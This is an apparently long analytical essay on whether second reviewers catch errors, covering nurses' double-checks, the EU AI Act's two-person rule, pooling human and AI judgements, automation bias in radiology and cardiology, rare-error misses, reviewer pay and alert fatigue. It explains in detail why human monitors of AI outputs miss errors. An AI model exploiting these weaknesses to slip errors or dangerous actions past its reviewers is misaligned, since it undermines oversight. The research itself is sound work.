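Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and other details separately. In a primed double-check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and found little good evidence that double-checking works. Only three of the 13 studies it found were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses double-checked as required. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

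Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a larger study in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Westbrook (2026) reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses did a truly independent one only 1% of the time and shared information during the check in 93% of cases. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with the required check and 71 without it, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, as an error.

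The study therefore provides plenty of evidence about double-checking as nurses practise it, but almost none about independent checks. When nurses could choose whether to get a second check, doses that had one had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37 for those that didn't). Nurses may have asked for help when it was most useful, but those who asked were also less likely to be doing two things at once, which could explain some of the difference.

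A children's intensive care unit in the United States ended most of its mandatory double-checks of medicines. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) found no difference in error rates or patient harm after the change. The data covered 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines over 40 months, according to Patient Safety Solutions, and a double-check took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 for a single check. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else improved at the same time, and even this many doses might not be enough to detect a change in very rare harms.

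A randomised trial has since tested the independent version. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair, in random order. Nurses who checked alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently detected 77.7%.

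If the nurses' misses had been unrelated and each had worked as carefully as when alone, the pairs would have detected about 89% of errors. Instead, they performed as if the two nurses' misses had a correlation of about 0.49, close to the 0.5 in the earlier example. This figure reflects both the errors that were hard for both nurses and any loss of effort, and the trial suggests that both played a part.

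| Nurses | Checking alone | Independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Among the less experienced nurses, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, correlated errors can't explain it, because a second checker who misses exactly the same errors as the first wouldn't lower the detection rate. The individual nurses must then have become less careful. There is some sign of this in the less experienced nurses' detection rate, which was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook and colleagues call this social loafing, which is much the same as Sagan's shirking.

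Westbrook now wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second check. The case rests mainly on the time this would save, since a double-check added about five minutes per set of medicines in the trial. The evidence on detection is weaker than the opinion piece suggests. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure can only describe each nurse individually, because pairs detected more of the errors than nurses working alone.

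Some reports also describe checkers doing very well. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2001 experiment in which an independent check caught 95% of errors planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders, regardless of workload. However, one careful person might have caught most of them too.

Telling nurses to be more independent may not be enough. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow the rule, ten of which looked at what affects whether they do. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and no second nurse to ask. Zhao and colleagues also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. They recommend keeping the requirement for higher-risk situations and providing the staff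 to carry it out. In Britain, the health research funder NIHR (2025) is supporting a five-year programme that includes a trial of safe single-checking, with measures including costs and harm to patients.

### Two people and one face

The EU's AI Act requires a second human reviewer in one situation. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on certain remote biometric identifications until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" them. Identification is remote when a system works out who someone is without their active involvement. The European Commission's example is comparing a security camera picture with an indexed collection of internet pictures. A camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance doesn't count as remote if people have to step up to it.

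Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 54* gives the lawmakers' reason for treating these systems as high-risk: technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results and discrimination, particularly by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. The two-person rule addresses false matches, since a match leads to action only if both reviewers confirm it. It doesn't help someone the system has failed to recognise. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, and in those fields a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

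How much protection two reviewers offer depends on how well people match faces, and people are surprisingly bad at matching unfamiliar ones. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students. Two officers with that miss rate would both accept about 2% of false matches if their errors were independent, and 8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

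The two reviewers' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. The system picks out people who look alike, so its false matches are probably harder than average for everyone. Both reviewers also know that the system has proposed a match, because they have been asked to confirm it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces, some of them labelled with an earlier decision that the faces did or did not match. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether volunteers believed that a computer or a person had made the decision. Volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs just as well with the labels, but they changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. A label that lowers this standard for one reviewer will tend to lower it for the other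 too.

Article 14(5) requires the two people to check "separately", which should at least keep them from influencing each other if organisations take the requirement more seriously than the nurses' hospital did. The system can still influence both of them. An organisation could reduce that influence by mixing known non-matches into the reviewers' work, so that a proposed match is no longer a strong hint that the match is correct.

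A second opinion from an algorithm might also be better than one from another person. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* that combining one forensic examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiner and the algorithm each judged the faces without seeing the other's answer, whereas a person signing off a machine's match sees the machine's answer.

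### Pooling judgements instead of signing off

People who sign off a decision in sequence see what came before and have to decide whether to object. An organisation can instead pool judgements by having everyone answer the original question independently and combining the answers with a rule. This prevents earlier answers from priming reviewers, and nobody has to judge when to overrule a machine.

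The Max Planck Institute for Human Development and its partners tested the effect of pooling diagnoses, using more than 40,000 that medical professionals and five AI models had made from over 2,100 written case descriptions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians, but groups that mixed people and models did better than groups of only one kind. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the result substantially. The researchers attribute this to people and models making different errors, as a person often knew the answer when the models failed.

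The benefit was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. This is probably because people or models that are wrong seldom name the same wrong disease, so an answer that several of them give is likely to be right. The study used models from the generation of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3, and people may add less to today's stronger ones. It also used written cases, not patients.

People who share a background gain less from combining their judgments. In *Tool and Trainer? (2025)*, an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been unrelated. Shared errors eliminated about two-thirds of the possible gain. Participants who had an AI's help during the task shared fewer errors and gained more from voting, so exposure to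 an AI does not always make people's mistakes more alike.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of pooling with ordinary review. In its pooling method, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. With two possible answers, this is a majority vote among two people and the AI. The researchers simulated pooling by recombining more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice and had the final say. Pooling was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

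The reason lies in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice ended up right | Independent tiebreaker was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. When the AI was wrong, they preserved more correct answers than the tiebreakers did. But the AI was right more often than not when it disagreed with the person, so keeping their own answer caused more errors than it prevented. In 100 typical cases, the tiebreakers settled about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, while the people who saw the advice settled about 18.

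Pooling can also let people who are less accurate than the machine improve on it. A majority vote corrects the machine when both people are right and it is wrong, and spoils its answer when both are wrong and it is right. If h is each person's accuracy, a is the machine's, and all errors are unrelated, the vote beats the machine alone when

h²(1 − a) > (1 − h)²a

If a machine is right 80% of the time, each person has to be right more than 67% of the time for the vote to beat the machine alone. The threshold rises to 75% for a machine that is right 90% of the time, and to about 91% for one that is right 99% of the time. Correlated errors change these thresholds, but people who are close to guessing can't meet them. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. By the same formula, the vote would be right about 69% of the time, far less often than the AI alone.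 Berger and colleagues made 16 comparisons of pooling to advice accompanied by an explanation. Pooling did worse in three of them, all in this dataset.

Pooling requires a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it takes more human work than using one reviewer but less than having two people check everything. An organisation can save its best experts for the disagreements. At least one person always supports the final decision, which may matter to a regulator. However, the tiebreakers in these datasets did not know they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who receives only disputed cases will know that a colleague's judgement differed from the AI's, and may guess which was which.

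## Can people catch the mistakes of an AI that is usually right?

The break-even formula assumes a fixed catch rate for each reviewer, but the rate also depends on the machine. Most reviewers see the machine's answer before working out their own, and if the machine is good, they spend most of their time confirming correct answers. Experiments suggest that both conditions make people miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

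### How a suggestion changes what people look for

A radiologist reading a scan without help looks for evidence, forms a view and checks it. A machine's suggestion can replace that search. The radiologist sees "normal", accepts it and stops looking. In 1996, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described automation bias as using a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A suggestion can also steer the search. The radiologist still looks, but starts from the suggested diagnosis, notices what fits it and explains away what doesn't. More effort would help a radiologist who has stopped looking, but might not help one whose search is guided by a wrong suggestion.

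In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the 40 cases |
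|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), did slightly better. If only 10% of the suggestions had been wrong and these readers had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 79%, while copying would have scored 90%.

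Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without prompts, but only 39% when they read with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. A hospital that tested its readers only without the AI would have greatly overestimated how many of the AI's misses they would catch when using it.

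Experience may protect reviewers more on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

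*Black Box Warning* cites a study from patient care in which software had wrongly labelled heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. This implies that they caught about 75% of the errors, far more than in the mammography experiment. That rate is still poor if the software is rarely wrong and clinicians also overturn some of its correct readings.

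### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an AI system malfunctions. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using images of the sound and a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first ten cases, six in the second ten, five in the third ten, and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, the images came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

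Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own classification, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Researchers call the second procedure cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before the machine's answer can influence them.

| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
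| Participants' accuracy with the AI | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Confidence in their own answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

While the AI was working well, participants lowered accuracy from 90% to 81.5%, so they must have overturned at least 9.5% of its correct answers. If they also caught 58% of its errors, as they did at the end, they overturned about 16% of its correct answers, and c/w was about 3.6. Because the AI was wrong only 10% of the time, c/w would have had to exceed 9 for participants to improve accuracy.

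Once the AI got worse, participants did better than the AI but worse than people judging the same sounds without it. A hospital could therefore have done better by removing the reviewers at the start, or by removing the AI later. Someone would have had to notice the change to know when to switch, but only six of the 48 participants mentioned after the experiment that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 reported it.

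Giving a judgement before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. In the last ten cases, people who did this scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The lower-scoring group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, even though they had the same mismatched sounds and images. But they abandoned many of their correct answers when they saw the AI's wrong ones.

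Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the disagreements made participants doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers had fallen by the third block of ten, while their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the doctors had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time, so the doctor should usually defer. But the doctor should have been suspicious of how often they disagreed. They would disagree in about 22% of cases with such an AI, and in 80% with one that is always wrong. Doctors who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can notice this pattern only if they keep count, and a doctor thinking about the next patient probably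 doesn't.

The experiment compressed a collapse into 40 cases, always in the same order. A real fault might be subtler or come and go. Participants also had no patient in front of them and no other test results. Still, they had no time pressure and could replay each recording as often as they liked, advantages many reviewers lack.

### Good advice and bad advice

Advice can also make people worse at things they do well on their own. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Better performance meant more concern about patients who had needed emergency attention and less about the others. Some participants saw an AI's estimate of the risk, some saw the patient's vital signs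 with the AI's notes on them, some saw both, and some had no AI.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants were more worried about the wrong patients. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, although one might have expected the notes to help participants check the predictions.

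The AI had struggled with cases that nurses found easy by themselves, but once nurses saw a misleading prediction, they got the easy cases wrong too. So even when people and machines make errors on different cases while working separately, a reviewer who sees the machine's answer may add less than we would expect from their separate results.

Training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

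Doctors with error-free advice gave the right diagnosis as their first choice 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with partly wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group's accuracy on the three with wrong advice was about 62%. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen the wrong advice. The course may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

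The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI's real mistakes. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, some with unedited advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time, and those who also saw step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30% of the time. But those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses chose the wrong one at the top 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list makes it look as though the alternatives have already been considered.

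Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Part of this gain may be because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no clear advantage.

People can also defer too little. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues recombined, people who disagreed with an AI mostly kept their own answer, which made them less accurate. People defer too much or too little because they often can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Morey and colleagues found that the nurses had this difficulty too, and do not think that lack of effort explains their results.

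### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a tool in clinical use would. The advice was wrong in 30% of the mammography test cases, in half of the written cases for one group of Pakistani doctors, and eventually for every heart sound. The researchers also made up most of the wrong advice, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. So the experiments can't show how many patients would be harmed in practice.

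Large trials of working systems have had more favourable results. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual way of reading scans, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial shows that an AI can help radiologists, but it did not test whether radiologists with AI support do better than the AI alone.

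An experiment in which the AI errs often exaggerates the total harm, but may not exaggerate the share of errors that people miss. Reviewers have far fewer chances to become suspicious when the AI errs in one case in a thousand than when it errs in one in three, and research on visual search suggests that this rarity makes each error easier to miss.

People miss more targets in a search when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

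Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three ways in which people can come to miss rare targets. After many images without a target, people learn that they can stop early and usually be right, so they examine less of each image. They may also need stronger evidence before they call something a target, even if they look straight at it. And their attention may be less strongly drawn to the features that a target would have. Making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the effect.

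People's minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 images. After a quarter of the images, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because people whose minds wandered took longer to say there was no target, whereas people searching for rare targets generally say so faster.

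Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that in an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, readers missed 30% of cancers when the cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were common. The effect may be larger for things people almost never see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

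None of these people were checking an AI's work. Someone who does is looking for the AI's rare errors, which may be flaws in an argument rather than shapes in a picture, so the size of the effect could differ. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code also had a rare target, one planted command among many ordinary ones.

In the 2005 experiment, the share of targets people found fell from 93% to 70%. Suppose the catch rate fell by the same proportion for the reviewer who catches 50% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. That reviewer would then catch about 38% of the errors. If the false override rate stayed at 2%, the reviewer would add more errors than they removed whenever the machine was wrong in less than about 5% of cases, instead of 3.8%.

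However, the false override rate may not stay the same. People who demand stronger evidence before objecting will also make fewer wrongful objections, and the formula implies that they should demand more as the machine improves. To that extent, the prevalence effect is a sensible adjustment, unless missed errors do much more harm than needless objections. But a reviewer who stops looking early or is distracted misses errors without becoming better at recognising correct answers.

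People's beliefs about the error rate seem to matter as well as the rate itself. Becker and colleagues found that inserting extra images with known targets helped people find the rare ones, apparently because targets then seemed more common. This could help explain the heart-sound experiment. Errors there became very common, but participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate and few noticed that its accuracy had fallen, so many may have kept searching as though errors were rare. Advertising a high accuracy figure, even a true one, may therefore lead reviewers to look less carefully.

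### What it costs to keep someone looking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that as an AI improves, employers have to pay reviewers more to concentrate. In an account of their work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative calls this the human-AI contracting paradox.

The argument assumes that the employer can see whether a final answer is right but not whether the reviewer examined it. Suppose the employer pays R for each correct answer, and careful checking costs the reviewer v in time and effort. A reviewer who approves everything is right whenever the machine is right, and earns R(1 − e) per case on average. A careful reviewer also corrects a share c of the machine's errors, which adds Rec but costs v. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if

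R > v/(ec)

If careful checking takes 10 cents' worth of effort and catches half of the errors, the reward R has to be more than $2 when the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, more than $20 at an error rate of 1%, and more than $200 at 0.1%. Because nearly every answer is correct, the employer pays this reward in nearly every case to get 10 cents' worth of effort. Fines could replace these rewards, but in the model pay cannot fall below zero.

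*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If reviewers are indifferent to risk and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. Target bonuses and other more complicated schemes based on accuracy can at best slow this growth. For reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the minimum cost under these schemes still has no upper limit, but it rises with the logarithm of 1/e, so it would triple instead of rising a hundredfold as the error rate fell from 10% to 0.1%.

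This result applies only when pay depends on whether final answers are correct. An employer who keeps the machine's original answers could instead pay reviewers a bounty for each error they correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to be more than $200, but the employer would pay it only once in about 2,000 cases, or about 10 cents per case on average. However, most reviewers would earn nothing for long periods, and people who dislike risk would want extra pay to accept that. The employer would also need a way to confirm that each correction was right. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors with known answers and rewarding people who find them, so that the reward for looking no longer depends on how often the machine fails.

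People also work carefully for reasons other than money. Doctors can lose their licences, programmers have to keep working with their own code, and intrinsic motivation reduces the prevalence effect, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative asserts that professional norms are not enough when an AI rarely fails, but the contracting model assumes this rather than testing it. The model probably fits paid content checkers better than surgeons.

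Where it does fit, an employer may reasonably rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. A better option is an AI with predictable weaknesses. If reviewers know that it fails mainly on handwritten forms, for example, they can concentrate on those, where errors are common enough to be worth looking for.

### Losing the skill to object

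Even a motivated reviewer can catch only the errors they can recognise, and relying on a machine may weaken that ability. In 1983, Bainbridge predicted that this would happen to plant operators. The best-known evidence in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

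The comparison covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small.

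The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed. For instance, once a clinic has an AI, its doctors may use it for the patients they are most worried about and examine lower-risk patients without it. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but they could not rule out such explanations. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively when it wasn't there, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

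The decline has to be weighed against the AI's benefits while doctors are using it. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors with such a system found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without one. Most patients could therefore benefit even if their doctors became worse at working alone. Patients whose growths the AI misses would be worse off, because their doctors would be less likely to find those growths unaided.

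## Do reviewers stop looking when they are asked too often?

Reviewers miss rare errors even when looking for them. If they have to answer dozens of requests a day, they may also stop looking. People usually call this alert fatigue, but the term covers at least three possible causes with different remedies.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, may decline over time. Bainbridge thinks it does so within about half an hour. Overload occurs when so many requests arrive, and so few of them matter, that the reviewer can't spare the effort to pick out the important ones. Habituation occurs when a reviewer has seen the same request so many times that they stop reading it, even if they are rested and have little else to do.

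| Explanation | Responses get worse when | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | The person has been at the task for longer | Breaks and shorter sessions |
| Overload | Requests are more numerous or less informative, or the work is harder | Fewer, more relevant requests |
| Habituation | The same request keeps coming back | Changing or retiring the request |

The three are hard to tell apart in ordinary work. A programmer two hours into a session with a coding agent has worked longer, answered more prompts and seen the same box more often than one who has just sat down. Vigilance perhaps fits permission prompts least well, because it concerns people waiting for a signal they might not notice. A prompt stops the work until someone answers it, so the programmer will notice it but may still overlook what it says.

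### A million reminders

Much of the research comes from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with warnings and reminders. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of having too much to do from the effect of getting used to alerts. They used the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine or a cancer screening. It also showed them about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings.

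Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders and looked for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Only one showed this pattern, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and its acceptance probably declined because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The results therefore fit overload better than habituation, but six reminders is a small sample. The network had also used electronic records since 2003, so its clinicians may have grown used to reminders long before the study.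 Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The 30% drop is also weaker evidence of overload than it appears, because dilution alone could produce most of it. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Suppose the software added one that nobody needed, and the clinician treated the others as before. The same number of acceptances would come from 4.2 reminders, and the acceptance rate would fall by 24%. That is within the 95% confidence interval for the measured drop, 18% to 40%, so the extra reminders may have taken no attention away from the useful ones.

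Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed its later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. Some of this is surely due to memory rather than fatigue, because a doctor whose patient has already refused a vaccine twice has good reason to dismiss the third reminder. However, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as patients who take many drugs.

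Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of public health messages that measured memory instead of acceptance, and dilution can't explain its result. For each additional message recipients got per week, the odds that they could recall what a message had said fell by 41%.

None of this tests vigilance, because the number of visits per year shows which clinicians were busier but not whether they became less careful as a shift went on.

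Doctors describe something closer to habituation. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One called alerts "part of the furniture", and another compared clearing them to whack-a-mole. Many recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest, often without feeling tired. Some had become more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but the old habit tended to return.

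Twenty interviews can't show how common this habit is, and the people interviewed may be wrong about why they click. But the habit could explain why the six new reminders in New York showed no decline. Someone who has learned to close a whole class of alerts will close a new one the first time it appears. This shortcut works only as long as every alert with a given title is irrelevant, because the person will also close an important one that looks the same.

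### What an override rate leaves out

In this research, doctors override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on with the original order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that reviews 44 studies, puts the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

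Doctors should override an alert that is wrong or irrelevant. For example, it may warn about an interaction between two drugs that the patient has taken together for years, or one that the doctor already plans to monitor. Across the studies, the proportion of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. So a high override rate may mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings, or that the software produces bad ones.

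*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected studies in which pharmacists or doctors reviewed overridden alerts and judged whether each override was appropriate. Four of the results show how little can be learned from the override rate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden per 100 alerts | Justified alerts heeded, at most |
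|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of drug alert | 96.2% | 84.5% | 15 | 20% |
| Doses in intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 | 40% |
| Doses for outpatients with kidney problems | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 | 28% |
| Drug allergies, outpatients | 68.8% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The last two columns follow from the others. Doctors overrode 78 of every 100 kidney alerts, and about 55 of those overrides were wrong. That is nearly four times as many wrong overrides as in the first row, although the override rate was lower.

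The last column is the closest measure here to a catch rate. It treats every alert the doctors accepted as justified, so the true rates may be lower. In the first row, doctors accepted only about 4 alerts in 100 and wrongly dismissed 15, so they heeded at most about a fifth of the alerts that deserved it. Most of their overrides were still right, because most of the alerts were useless.

Judgements of whether an override was appropriate should also be treated with caution. Raters within a study usually agreed, but in two 2016 studies of intensive care, raters judged 0% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate in one and 82% in the other. The hospitals' alerts may have differed that much, or the raters may have used different standards. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, in the same clinics and with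 the same software. They suggest that nurse practitioners having less training in pharmacology might be one reason. If so, some of the extra acceptances could be mistakes.

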